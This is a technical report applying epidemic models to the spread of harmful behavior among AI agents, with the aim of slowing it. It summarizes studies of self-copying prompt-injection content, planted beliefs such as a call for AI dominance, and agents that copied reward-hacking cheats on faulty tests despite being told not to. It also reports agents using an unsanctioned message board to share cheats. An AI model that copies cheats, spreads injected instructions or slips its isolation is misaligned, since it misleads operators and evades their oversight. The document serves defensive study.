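# Slowing the spread of harmful behavior between AI agents: protecting hubs, limiting exposure, quarantining content and filtering

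## How behavior spreads between AI agents and where it can be slowed

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to pursue a task over many steps. It keeps track of what it has done, makes plans, and acts through tools such as a web browser or a code editor. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) counts communication with other agents among the ways an agent acts on the world. Operators often run agents in teams that split up a project, and each agent may read and build on what the others write. The team relies on this sharing to do its work, but it can also pass a harmful instruction, a false belief or a way of cheating from one agent to the next.

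An agent network is any set of AI agents that can influence one another. A contact occurs each time one agent reads something another agent produced. An affected agent is one that has adopted the harmful behavior (studies often call such agents "infected"). The adoption probability is the chance that an agent adopts the behavior after one contact that carries it.

### Routes between agents

Harmful behavior can spread between agents through direct messages and, less visibly, through shared files. Coding agents edit the same folders, and a team may keep a common record of everyone's submissions. Content can also outlast the conversation in which it arrived through persistent memory, the notes an agent keeps for its own later sessions. Agents with web access can read public pages that other agents have written. A carrier is a file, page or memory entry that holds harmful content and can pass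 it to later readers.

These routes combine. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated personal assistants that kept private memories and could not message one another. They were linked only by the ordinary documents their users swapped. Content planted in a single document still reached 60–80% of the agents in the larger simulations, in chains of up to eight hand-offs. The assistants could contact outside servers, which helped keep the content intact. Without that help, it degraded at each step.

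Operators do not always know which routes exist between agents. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 public set-ups for testing agents. In one of them, two software environments that looked separate shared a default network, and the researchers passed data from one to the other. Switching off the receiver's network closed the path. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated used an unsanctioned message board to swap ways to cheat.

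### Instructions, beliefs and techniques

The nearest equivalent of a computer worm among AI agents is harmful content that includes an instruction to copy it. An agent reads a text that tells it to do something and to repeat the text in whatever it writes next. If the agent complies, the next reader gets the same instruction. Sometimes the text spreads with little need for compliance, because a shared memory stores incoming text word for word and serves it to every agent that consults the memory.

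Beliefs and goals spread by persuasion. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) put one agent already converted to an idea among five others on a coding project and let each run for 30 turns. They counted an agent as affected only if its memory file clearly advocated the idea at the end. A call for AI dominance over humans spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmless causes spread more easily. For example, the Haiku agents resisted AI dominance but took up whale conservation.

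Agents may also copy a forbidden technique simply because it works. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so no correct solution could pass. The instructions told agents to report such a problem and forbade them to work around it. Of agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid found that the main cause was a single line telling teams that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests. Once an accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

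Nobody attacked these teams, which used ordinary released models and instructed every agent not to cheat. The task itself led the first agent to cheat, and the next agent copied the cheat because it faced the same impossible test. Scanning for suspicious instructions would not catch this, because the cheat spreads through code that appears to solve the problem.

Cheating also spreads without a common record. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Each agent saw the work of six neighbors, and no submission was marked as accepted. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. These results all come from one kind of task, though, and models differ a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it could see an accepted cheat.

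Adoption also varies within a single model. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained small open models until they cheated on coding tests, then gave their code to 14 other models as reference material. With ten examples from one such source, Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated in 77% of its submissions and GPT-5.5 in under 1%. But when GPT-5.5 failed at first and had to revise after seeing the test results, it cheated in 25% of those episodes. Testing a model on a single attempt can therefore greatly understate how often it cheats when revising after a failure.

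Agents can be much more likely to adopt a harmful behavior than to start one. In tests by Wu and colleagues, four model set-ups took prohibited actions in 0–5% of ordinary tasks, but in 40–95% of tasks where they inherited work already heading toward such actions. The samples were small (20 scenarios, one run each), but the gap is wide. Even if agents rarely start a harmful behavior, a large network can make enough decisions that a first case becomes likely. If each decision has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a first case, then 10,000 independent decisions have a 63% chance of producing at least one.

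### Two models of an outbreak

Epidemiologists model an outbreak by sorting a population into groups and specifying how fast members move between them. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (Pastor-Satorras, Castellano and colleagues, 2015) describes the two standard models. Let *s* be the share of agents that are susceptible and *i* the share that are affected. Let β be the rate at which one affected agent affects others when all the others are susceptible, and μ the rate at which affected agents recover.

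In the SIR model (susceptible, infected, recovered), an agent that recovers stays immune:

di/dt = βsi − μi, with ds/dt = −βsi

In the SIS model (susceptible, infected, susceptible), it can be affected again:

di/dt = βi(1 − i) − μi

The β term is the rate of new cases, and it is a product because each new case requires an affected agent and a susceptible one. The μ term is the rate of recoveries. Early on, nearly every agent is susceptible, so both models reduce to di/dt ≈ (β − μ)i. The outbreak therefore grows exponentially if β exceeds μ and fades otherwise.

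The two models differ later in the outbreak. An SIR outbreak always ends because it uses up the susceptible agents, while an SIS outbreak can settle at a constant level, with a fraction 1 − μ/β of the agents affected. If β is twice μ, half of the agents are then affected at any given moment, even though each of them keeps recovering.

Whether SIS or SIR fits an agent network depends on how agents recover. Wiping an agent's working context leaves the same model with the same weaknesses, which is SIS. To get SIR, the operator has to immunize the agent by hardening, filtering or removing it so that it can't take up or pass on the behavior. An experiment by Vaid suggests what a wipe achieves. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a fresh problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, against 32% for agents that had not seen one. When a new agent took over with only the old agent's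 notes, the figure fell to 39%. The wipe therefore removed most of the effect of exposure, but it gave no protection against the next exposure, which may come within minutes if the carrier is still in the shared folder.

*Behind the Prompt* (2026) also used the SIS model to describe how mentions of technical capabilities moved between online communities of agents, because the communities alternated between active and inactive.

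### The reproduction number and its three factors

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of further agents that one affected agent affects. Spread grows while R is above 1. In the equations above, R at the start of an outbreak is simply β/μ, which is tidy but not much help to an operator. It is more useful to break R into things that somebody can change:

R = contacts while affected × carrying share × adoption probability

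Contacts while affected are the occasions on which other agents read the affected agent's output before it recovers or someone stops it. Their number depends on how widely other agents read that output and how long the agent stays affected. The carrying share is the fraction of those contacts in which the harmful content is present. It should be a separate factor because much of what an affected agent writes may be routine work, and because an operator can remove harmful content from a channel without closing it. The classical formula, as *An object simulation model for modeling hypothetical disease epidemics* gives it, includes only infection probability, duration and number of contacts.

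Suppose other agents read an affected agent's output 20 times before a reset, a quarter of those readings include the harmful content, and 30% of the exposed readers adopt the behavior. Each affected agent then spreads it to an average of R = 20 × 0.25 × 0.3 = 1.5 others. Starting from one agent, the tenth round of transmission produces about 58 new cases.

Delamater, Street and colleagues (2019) stress in *Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)* that R measures how many new cases each case causes, not how quickly they occur. Ten rounds of spread might take two weeks between assistants whose users exchange reports, or a few minutes between agents in a chat. The paper also distinguishes R₀, which assumes that the whole population is susceptible, from the effective R, which accounts for members who are already immune. Immunizing agents lowers the effective R but does not change R₀.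 Here, R alone means the effective R.

Being above or below the threshold does not guarantee whether a behavior will spread. In the simplest model, a single case with R = 1.5 still dies out by chance two times in three. With R = 0.75, a single case leads on average to an outbreak of four agents, including the first, before it stops. That is tolerable if first cases are rare, but much less so if they occur every hour.

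Hu and colleagues derived a version of R for agents that learn from one another's code. Unlike the general formula, it shows how the spread of cheating depends on task difficulty. Each agent sees *k* earlier submissions that passed the tests. The chance that it adopts a cheat when exactly one of those submissions contains it is θ, and the chance that it solves the task without any such example is *u*. When cheats are rare, their share of passing submissions grows if kθ/u is above 1. With k = 5 and θ = 0.1, kθ/u is about 0.6 on tasks that agents solve 80% of the time, so the cheat fades. On tasks they solve 30% of the time, it is about 1.7, and the cheat spreads because there are too few honest solutions to dilute it. In the experiments, cheating grew along chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents working on hard tasks.

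### Where each measure acts

Throttling limits how many agents a message or an agent can reach, or how fast it can reach them, so an affected agent makes fewer contacts. Isolating or resetting an affected agent also reduces its contacts, because other agents have less time to read its output. In the worked example, capping readings at 10 instead of 20 lowers R from 1.5 to 0.75.

Quarantining content means holding back suspect messages or files until someone has checked them. This reduces the share of contacts between agents that carry anything harmful, without changing how often agents read one another.

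An agent-level filter is a check or an instruction at a single agent. It lowers the adoption probability when applied to text before the agent reads it or before the agent stores it in memory, and lowers the carrying share when applied to the agent's outgoing text.

Because the factors multiply, halving any one of them halves R, and cutting all three by a fifth nearly halves it (1.5 × 0.8³ ≈ 0.77). Vaid's agents copied an accepted cheat 94% of the time. At that rate, R stays below 1 only if each affected agent's cheat reaches no more than about one reader on average. Modest throttling cannot achieve that in a team where every member reads the same record, so the operator has to remove the cheat from the record or make the agents much less likely to copy it.

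A hub is an agent, file or channel with far more links or readers than most. Protecting hubs means throttling, quarantining or filtering at those points, so it acts on the same three factors. Hubs matter because R is an average, and a few agents with many readers can account for most of it. Suppose 95 agents have two readers each and five have 60, the content reaches every reader, and 30% of them adopt it. If each agent is equally likely to be the affected one, R is about 1.5. Stopping transmission from the five hubs lowers R to about 0.6, while stopping it from five of the other agents lowers it only to about 1.4.

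### Where the comparison with disease is weak

Ideas and behaviors can change substantially within a few transmissions between agents, whereas pathogens often mutate that quickly but seldom behave much differently as a result. Papadopoulos and colleagues followed ideas down chains of up to ten agents and found that some lost their original message but spread just as well. One plea for AI rights became a vaguer custom of agents honoring one another. Hu and colleagues found a more worrying change. As the cheating code passed down some chains, the comments justifying it became more common and more persuasive. The probability of adoption at the first step may therefore be a poor guide to the probability at the sixth, and a filter tuned to the original wording may miss later versions.

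Repeated exposure also adds less than it would in the simple models. In one of Vaid's experiments, 17% of agents running the model gpt-5.6-terra cheated when they could see no accepted cheat, 58% when they could see one, and 68% when they could see three. If each cheat had acted independently, the rate with three would have been about 89%. The first cheat accounted for most of the increase, which suggests that the number of different agents a carrier reaches matters more than how often each of them sees the behavior.

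People do not usually want to catch a disease, but Pastor-Satorras and colleagues note that social contagion involves intentional acts and often benefits both sides. An agent likewise benefits from copying a cheat that passes the test, at least by the measure the system uses to grade it. Cheating can also bring an agent more contacts. Hu and colleagues found that several orchestrators, the agents that hand out tasks, picked a cheating coder more often than an honest version of the same model.

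Other differences partly favor the defender. An operator can wipe an agent, restore it from a clean copy, or change the instructions of a thousand agents at once, and no health service can do anything similar with people. But copies of one model share its weaknesses, and copying an affected agent together with its memory creates a new case without any contact between agents.

Delamater and colleagues point out that cases in a human epidemic are so hard to count that researchers nearly always estimate R₀ afterwards, from models or blood tests. The operator of an agent network can log which agent read what and when, and so can come much closer to counting transmissions directly. But logs of approved channels would not have shown the data crossing between Wu and colleagues' two environments, or the messages on a board that nobody had planned for.

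## Measuring the spread before choosing a measure

To bring R below 1, an operator has to cut transmission by more than 1 − 1/R, which is a third if R is 1.5 and 95% if R is 20. Published estimates of R for agent networks span roughly this range. Some of the variation reflects real differences between networks, but much of it comes from what the researchers counted and assumed, so it is safer for operators to measure R on their own network than to rely on a published estimate.

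### Channels and contacts

Measuring the spread starts with a list of every channel through which one agent's output can reach another. The list should include application accounts and caches as well as messages, files, memory and public pages. Anything that persists can link two agents that never run at the same time.

Wu and colleagues used freshly generated, harmless strings as markers when they passed data between two supposedly separate environments. The receiver had no copy of the marker and could not read it before it was sent, so a later successful read meant that the data had crossed. In a second system, which gives each project its own network, the sender could read its own marker but the receiver's request timed out. Without the sender's check, the receiver's read might have failed only because the marker was never there.

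A working channel only makes contact possible. The contact graph records the contacts that happened, with a timestamped arrow from A to B each time B reads something A wrote. Content can travel from A through B to C only if B read A's text before writing what C read, so a graph without timestamps includes many routes that content could not have taken.

The measurement should count how often agents read messages as well as the links between them. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) compares two cases mathematically. R rises as links are added if each new link brings its own traffic, but stays the same if each agent splits a fixed amount of output among its recipients. Two networks with the same links can therefore have very different values of R.

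### Tracing who affected whom

The easiest way to trace spread is to put a unique, harmless string in a test document and search for it in later files and memories. Such strings survive ordinary handling fairly well. In *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), the best-surviving visible markers remained more than 60% of the time even when a language model had extracted the text from a web page. For cases where the marker is missing, *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) describes checking for partial overlap in wording, then for similarity of meaning. Checking for overlap fails when a model rewrites the text completely. Checking for similar meaning still works after rewriting, but it can also link two agents that came up with the same thing independently.

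A marker can show that text traveled but not that a reader changed its behavior, so the operator also needs a definition of an affected agent and a rule for assigning each case a source. *Share-Borne AI Virus* dates each case to when the agent first saved the planted goal to memory or wrote a file containing it. Among the files the agent had read before then, the source is the most recent one that came from an affected agent or was an original planted document. Where the researchers could check the source file, it contained the planted content in 23 of 24 links. Few cases had more than one candidate source, as 90% of the agents affected after the start had read no known carrier before the file assigned as their source.

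Using read logs to keep only pairs in which one agent read the other's output removes most unrelated pairs before any matching begins. Those pairs can otherwise produce many false links. *Sample size calculation for phylogenetic case linkage* (Wohl, Giles and Lessler, 2021) calculates how often researchers link the wrong patients when they compare pathogen genomes, and the same arithmetic applies to comparing texts. Suppose a rule catches 95% of true pairs and wrongly links 1% of unrelated ones. With 100 affected agents, about a third of its links are false, because each agent has about two true partners and 97 unrelated agents. If the rule wrongly links 12% of unrelated pairs, 86% of its links are false.

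### Adoption probability

Exposing unaffected agents to the content once each and counting how many take it up gives an estimate of adoption. The content should arrive in the form it would take in the real network. Wu and colleagues found that one model, deepseek-v4-flash, carried out a prohibited action in 40% of cases when asked directly and in 85% when it inherited the same action as work in progress. In a network where agents inherit work this way, a test with direct requests would have underestimated that model's adoption rate by more than half.

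An agent that does no harm may also have failed to act rather than resisted. When the researchers cut the inherited work short, deepseek-v4-flash did no harm in 60 trials, but it never completed the task safely either. It timed out in 22 trials and left the other 38 unresolved. Scoring these as 60 refusals would badly mislead an operator about what happens when the work arrives complete.

A small sample can miss an adoption rate high enough for the behavior to spread. Zero adoptions in 20 trials is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to 14%. If each affected agent has 20 readers and everything it writes carries the content, R could still be as high as 2.8. In that network, R is below 1 only if the adoption rate is below 5%, and showing that at the same confidence level takes 59 trials with no adoptions.

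Contacts and adoption need separate estimates because either can change alone. Niu and colleagues planted a false claim in groups of six agents running grok-4.3 and varied the number of links. With two, four and five links per agent, the first agent affected an average of 0.67, 1.33 and 1.67 others, while the adoption probability stayed at one third. The experiment is artificial because each agent saw reliability scores for its own information and its neighbor's claim and always followed the higher one, so the scores fixed the adoption rate in advance. It still shows that adding links can more than double R without changing the adoption probability.

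In the 12 tasks that the researchers ran to the end, the claim reached 20% of the other agents with two links and 33% with four or five. Four links were enough for it to reach every agent whose score made it susceptible, so the fifth added nothing.

### Estimating R from early cases

Suppose a trace shows that the first ten agents affected went on to affect 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3 and 8 others. That is 15 transmissions from ten agents, so R is 1.5. The top two agents caused 11 of the 15.

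The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of about 0.8, and the average falls to 0.78 without the agent that affected eight others. Ten cases are too few to establish that this outbreak was above the threshold, so an operator should plan for the upper end of the range.

Only early cases should count toward the average number of agents each case spreads to. Wohl and colleagues point out that the average over a finished outbreak is always (cases − introductions) / cases, because every affected agent has one source, except those that started the outbreak. If one planted file starts an outbreak that reaches 30 agents, counting its first reader as the introduction, the average is 29/30, or 0.97, whether the outbreak took an hour or a month. An operator who averages over all cases will therefore always conclude that the spread was just below the threshold of 1.

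*Determinants of Transmission Risk*, a study of Ebola in Guinea, found that each patient infected an average of 0.89 other people. The average was 1.77 in the first generation of cases and 0.70 in later ones.

Agents affected late also have fewer unaffected agents left to influence, and the record may stop before they pass anything on. *Practical considerations for measuring the effective reproductive number, Rt* warns that case-based estimates are always too low near the end of the data unless researchers correct for this. Dimitriou, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Markovian dynamics and effective reproduction number in COVID-19*, found a similar shortfall in contact-tracing records from Cyprus. During the first wave, daily averages from these records fell below a model-based estimate on 28 of 31 days. The results were more accurate when they left out the last level of each transmission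 tree, which consisted mostly of people with no known onward cases.

The cutoff should depend on when an agent became affected, not on whether it affected others, and it should leave each counted agent enough time to do so. Dropping every agent that affected no one would double R to 3 in the worked example.

### Estimating concentration

The simplest measure of concentration is the share of transmissions that the top fifth of affected agents cause. It needs a baseline because chance alone produces some concentration. If all agents were alike and each affected one other on average, 37% would affect no others and the top fifth would cause half of all transmissions.

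Epidemiologists therefore also fit a dispersion parameter, k, defined so that the number of others each case affects has a variance of R + R²/k. *Low dispersion in the infectiousness of COVID-19 cases implies difficulty in control* explains that a small k means a few superspreaders drive the outbreak, so preventing superspreading can control it. When k is very large, the number of others each case affects varies only by chance, so control can't rely on preventing superspreading. In the worked example, k is about 0.5.

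Estimates of k are even more sensitive to the choice of cases than estimates of R. *An open-access database of infectious disease transmission trees to explore superspreader epidemiology* reports that excluding cases at the ends of chains raised its estimates of k about tenfold, and that diseases that had looked like clear examples of superspreading no longer did.

A single planted case that dies out is very weak evidence that a network is safe, and concentration makes it weaker. The two-in-three chance, given earlier, that a single case with R = 1.5 dies out assumes a k of 1. The chance is only 42% if all agents are alike, but 77% if k is 0.5, because the first agent is probably one of the many that affect nobody. At that k, it would take about a dozen separate introductions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one outbreak.

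### Spread through shared documents

*Share-Borne AI Virus* is the fullest attempt so far to measure all of this among agents. The researchers built 36 simulated workflows, in settings from customer support to social gatherings. Each workflow had 3 to 12 people, with one assistant per person, and ran for 10 to 20 time steps. One document carried planted content. The researchers ran each workflow twice with each of four models, using the same model for every assistant in a run. A language model judged whether memories and files carried the content, and a manual audit of its labels found no errors.

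When an unaffected agent read a file that repeated the planted belief, it adopted the belief with a probability between 0.69 and 1.00, depending on the model. Between 18% and 55% of unaffected agents' readings were of such files. This encounter rate rises as more agents become affected, so the better guide to what one affected agent will do is the share of its files that repeat the belief. Overall, that share was 69%. It was 83–86% for GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and about half that for GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi-K2.6. Much of the advantage of Luna and Kimi therefore came from repeating the belief less often in their files rather than from resisting it when they read it.

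The measured spread also depends on how "affected" is defined. Among DeepSeek agents, 98% took up the planted goal, but only 71% also kept the instruction to pass it on. The 98% figure is the right one for counting harm, while the 71% figure is right for forecasting a chain that depends on that instruction.

To measure survival per hop, the researchers recorded how many hand-offs deep each run got. Many chains stopped only because the simulation ended, including 65 of 69 for DeepSeek, so they estimated the chance of continuing as

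continuation = further hops / (further hops + genuine stops)

where further hops are those beyond the first. Take five runs that reach hops 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4, with the last two cut off by the end of the simulation. They contain nine further hops and three genuine stops, which gives 0.75. Treating all five as genuine stops would give 0.64.

Workflows this small can't show much about R, so the researchers added three larger ones, each with 30 agents, up to 60 time steps and three planted documents. They ran each larger workflow once per model. In the table, adoption and continuation come from the small workflows, and the other columns come from the large ones.

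| Model | Adoption per carrying file read | Continuation per hop | R, affected by step 15 | R, affected in steps 16–30 | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.69 | 0.71 | 1.32 | 0.94 | over 1,000 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 2.12 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 1.57 | 0.57 | 1.18 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.59 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Each early R was calculated from only 19 to 30 agents. Kimi has the highest value despite its modest adoption probability, mostly because a single agent affected 19 others. Without that agent, Kimi's early R would be about 1.4. The number of Luna's chains halved every two hops in the small workflows, yet its early R in the large ones was above 1. Both are possible because an outbreak can grow while many individual chains die out.

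Across the 12 large runs, 53% of affected agents affected no one and the top 20% caused 69% of transmissions. Agents affected late had less time to affect others, but this explains only part of the pattern. Among agents affected by step 30, 43% still affected no one and the top 20% caused 62%. The three biggest spreaders were each the most widely read agent in their run. Among agents with at least five turns, well-connected agents were about as likely to adopt the content as the rest (93% versus 92%).

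These values of R are specific to the simulation. The researchers set up the large workflows so that outbreaks would neither die out nor saturate immediately, and the assistants had help from the outside server. In a test on DeepSeek-V4-Flash without that server, the planted document fully affected 21% of agents. The content stopped spreading mainly because affected agents left it out of the files they wrote, which happened 32% of the time at the first hop and about 65% at the next two.

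The researchers also couldn't have predicted the spread from a diagram of the workflow. In the small workflows, group size, density, number of hand-offs and other standard measures barely correlated with how far the content spread (between −0.05 and 0.07). With Luna and Kimi, individual workflows ranged from no agents affected to all of them. These small networks had random links and no pronounced hubs, so structure may still matter in other networks, but a diagram can't replace a trace of how content spread.

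### The AgentWorm model

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives a much more alarming projection. The researchers tested self-copying content on OpenClaw, an open-source platform for personal agents, in 2,250 trials with five models. A trial succeeded if the content was saved in the agent's settings, ran after a restart and appeared in the agent's later messages. Success rates ranged from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for Minimax-M2.5.

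The researchers then assumed that each agent contacts five others per cycle and multiplied. Five contacts at 84% give 4.20 new cases per affected agent per cycle, and at 40% they give 2.00. They put these numbers into an SIS model of 40,000 agents in which operators clean 5% of affected agents each cycle. To compare spread with recovery, they converted both into continuous rates:

ln(1 + new cases per cycle) / −ln(1 − share cleaned per cycle)

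The ratio is between 21 and 32, far above the threshold of 1, and 95–97% of agents are affected at any given time. Even if operators clean half of the affected agents every cycle, 37–58% remain affected.

The success rates were measured, but the five contacts per cycle were not, and the model's outcome depends heavily on that number. The modeled outbreak dies out with one contact per cycle if the success rate is average and half of the affected agents are cleaned each cycle.

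The success rate isn't quite an adoption probability per contact either, because each trial allowed up to three attempts of up to eight turns. The first attempt succeeded against Kimi-K2.5 22% of the time. Using that rate lowers the estimate from 2.00 new cases per cycle to 1.1, and lowers the share of agents affected in the version with rapid cleaning from 37% to about 7%. The success rate can also understate spread, because an agent can pass the content on without running it. Kimi-K2.5 passed it on in 55% of trials, and a forecast of spread should count those.

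The model also treats all agents as alike. Differences in adoption alone have little effect on its accuracy. If half the agents adopt the behavior 84% of the time and half 40%, and contacts are random, each affected agent produces 3.1 new cases per cycle, the same as if every agent adopted it 62% of the time. The model becomes less accurate when the most exposed agents are also the most widely read.

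Suppose a network has 90 workers and 10 coordinators. An affected worker affects 0.1 workers and 0.4 coordinators on average, and an affected coordinator affects 4 workers. Averaged over all 100 agents, each affects 0.85 others, which looks safe. But one worker affects 0.4 coordinators, who affect 1.6 workers, so the outbreak grows every two rounds. Niu and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both handle this with a next-generation matrix, a table of how many agents of each type one agent of each type affects:

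| | From a worker | From a coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| New workers affected | 0.1 | 4 |
| New coordinators affected | 0.4 | 0 |

The correct R is the table's largest eigenvalue, the factor by which cases multiply per round once the mix of types settles. Here it is about 1.3.

The 30-agent runs offer a rough test of whether agents are alike in how much they spread the behavior. In the Luna runs they were. No agent affected more than three others, and the top 20% caused 49% of transmissions, almost exactly what chance would produce. In the Kimi and DeepSeek runs, agents differed even though all agents within a run used the same model, so the differences must have come from their positions and tasks. In every outbreak, the number of affected agents grew at a roughly steady rate of about one every two steps, because agents exchanged files only at limited intervals and fewer unaffected agents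 remained over time.

Zhang and colleagues expect slower spread outside the laboratory, where other traffic dilutes the content and people may notice odd requests. Their projection is best read as an upper range for a dense, unprotected network. How much transmission must be cut depends on the estimate used: a quarter to a half for an early R of 1.3 to 2.1, but 95% or more for a ratio of 21 to 32.

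### First cases and recovery

Both of those studies planted the first case. Wu and colleagues also model how it arises. In their model, an agent session can turn harmful on its own ("mutation"), adopt harmful work from another session, or recover. They add a state between susceptible and affected for sessions that have read the harmful content but not yet acted on it. If all sessions are alike, R reduces to the earlier formula, with contacts and carrying share combined into a single count of hand-offs.

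Recovery covers both an agent correcting itself and an operator isolating or resetting it. The two need separate counts, because an operator who shuts down every affected agent within minutes can't tell whether the agents would have stopped by themselves. The affected agents in *Share-Borne AI Virus* would not have, since they still held the content in memory at essentially every check up to 15 steps later.

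The model also separates the rate of first cases from R. When R is below 1, each first case leads to 1/(1 − R) cases in total, so at R = 0.75, halving the number of first cases reduces the total as much as lowering R to 0.5. When R is above 1, reducing the rate of first cases only delays the outbreak.

So far this is more a framework than a set of estimates. Wu and colleagues measured stand-ins for the mutation rate and the adoption probability, but not hand-off rates, recovery rates or R. Their sample of 20 ordinary tasks per model was too small to detect a mutation rate of one in a thousand.

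### Where to start

Concentration is the first figure to check because, when it is high, a small intervention can be enough. In the worked example, stopping transmission from the top two agents would lower R from 1.5 to 0.4, but those agents were identified only after the spread. A fair test ranks agents and files by how widely others read them in one period, then measures what share of the next period's transmissions came from those ranked highest. Files need their own ranking because a popular file can keep affecting readers long after its author has moved on. If the ranking predicts transmission well, protecting hubs comes first. In a network like Luna's, protecting hubs would gain little, so the operator needs measures that act on every agent.

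If spread is even and agents have many contacts, throttling is the natural place to start. The amount needed depends on R. When R is 1.5, cutting the number of different readers by 40% is enough, provided the content doesn't reach the excluded readers another way. When R is 4 or more, the throttling needed would probably stop the agents from doing their jobs.

A high carrying share favors quarantine, especially when a few files account for most of the harmful readings. High survival per hop also favors quarantine. At DeepSeek's 0.98, the content fades too slowly for waiting to help.

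An agent-level filter can help most when the adoption probability is high. With adoption at 1.00 and R at 1.59, the filter must stop at least 37% of adoptions to bring R below the threshold, and more if the true R is higher. If adoption varies widely between agents, it makes sense to start with those that are both susceptible and widely read. If affected agents rarely recover unaided, as in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, finding and isolating them sooner reduces R directly, and the operator can calculate the reduction from the times in the trace.

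## Protecting the best-connected agents: what network theory predicts

When a few agents cause most of the spread, an operator can protect those agents first. Network theory predicts how many agents need protection before R falls below 1. Most of the theory comes from physicists who modeled diseases and computer viruses. In their models, immunizing a member of the network cuts all of its links. An operator who filters a hub gets the same benefit only if the filter always works.

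### Why hubs raise R

Hubs, the agents with many links, are more likely to pick up a behavior because more links lead to them, and once they have it, they spread it to more agents.

In an example network of 1,000 agents, 900 have 4 links each and 100 have 40. Here *k* is an agent's degree (its number of links), not the dispersion parameter. P(k) is the share of agents with degree *k*, and angle brackets mean an average over all agents. T is the probability that an affected agent passes the behavior along a given link before it recovers or someone stops it. T accounts for all the contacts on that link, the carrying share and the adoption probability, and is 0.1 in this example.

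Newman, in *The spread of epidemic disease on networks*, derives the threshold by following links. An agent with *k* links sits at the end of *k* of them, so a randomly chosen link leads to an agent of degree *k* with probability kP(k)/⟨k⟩. That agent has k − 1 other links and passes the behavior along each with probability T. Adding up over all degrees gives

R = T(⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩)/⟨k⟩

In the example, ⟨k⟩ is 7.6 and ⟨k²⟩ is 174.4, so R is about 2.2. Only 10% of agents are hubs, but 53% of links lead to one. An affected hub affects 39 × 0.1 = 3.9 others, and an affected ordinary agent 3 × 0.1 = 0.3. Weighting these by how often a link leads to each type gives

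R = 0.53 × 3.9 + 0.47 × 0.3 ≈ 2.05 + 0.14 ≈ 2.2

If the same links were divided equally, every agent would have 7.6 links and R would be 0.66. The average number of links is therefore a poor predictor of whether a behavior will spread. In one of Newman's examples, spread began once T reached 0.33, whereas the threshold was 0.56 in a model that ignored the network.

The formula assumes that the network is uncorrelated, meaning hubs have no special tendency to link to other hubs, and that it has few short loops. Short loops make the formula overstate R, because two affected agents may reach the same third agent. In the example, each hub would have links to about 21 of the other 99 hubs. This creates more short loops than the formula assumes, so the true R is somewhat below 2.2.

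It also assumes that links work in both directions, and in an agent network they often don't. If links are one-way, an agent's chance of picking up the behavior depends on how many others it reads, while its onward spread depends on how many others read it. R is then T times the average product of these two numbers, divided by the average number of readers per agent. If the 100 most widely read agents were no more likely than others to read widely themselves, R in the example would be only 0.76. The most dangerous hub reads many agents and is read by many, such as a coordinator that reads every worker's report and writes every worker's instructions. An agent that broadcasts to thousands but reads only a few vetted sources is less dangerous, unless an attacker can reach it directly.

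Hubs also lose their special role if each agent has a fixed amount of output to divide among its links. Newman shows that if T falls in proportion to 1/k, a disease can't spread, however the links are distributed. In that model, each agent can transmit at most one case in total. A busy agent could transmit more, but R would still depend only on that total and the average degree, not on how unequal the degrees are.

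Agents that meet only through shared files form a network with two kinds of member. Newman also solves this case, using men and women as the two kinds. Whether something spreads depends on the product of two factors, one for agents and one for files. A few files that very many agents use can therefore push spread above the threshold even if all agents use an equally small number of files, which is another reason to rank files as well as agents.

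### Random immunization and targeted immunization

Immunizing a randomly chosen fraction *g* of agents multiplies R by 1 − g. Spread stops growing when g reaches 1 − 1/R. In the example, that is 54%, or about 545 agents, most of which contribute little to the spread.

Starting with the hubs means immunizing far fewer agents. Ordinary agents contribute 0.14 to R and hubs contribute 2.05, so R falls to 1 when 0.86/2.05, or 42%, of the hubs remain susceptible. The operator has to immunize the other 58%, which is about 59 agents, or 6% of the network. A filter that blocks 58% of adoptions at every hub would also reduce R to 1.

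In *Immunization of complex networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani used the SIS model to compare random immunization with immunizing the best-connected members on two kinds of network. In the first kind, every member had a similar number of links, so choosing the best-connected members worked no better than choosing at random. Random immunization stopped the infection once it covered 38.5% of members.

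The second kind was scale-free, meaning that the share of members with *k* links falls as a power of *k*, roughly k⁻³ in this case, so a few members have far more links than average. Members with between 2*k* and 4*k* links are about four times rarer than those with between *k* and 2*k*, but the square of their degree is about four times larger, so each doubling of degree adds about the same amount to ⟨k²⟩. As the network grows, its largest hubs get larger, and ⟨k²⟩ rises without limit while ⟨k⟩ stays constant. R rises with ⟨k²⟩, so the fraction of members that random immunization must cover approaches 100%.

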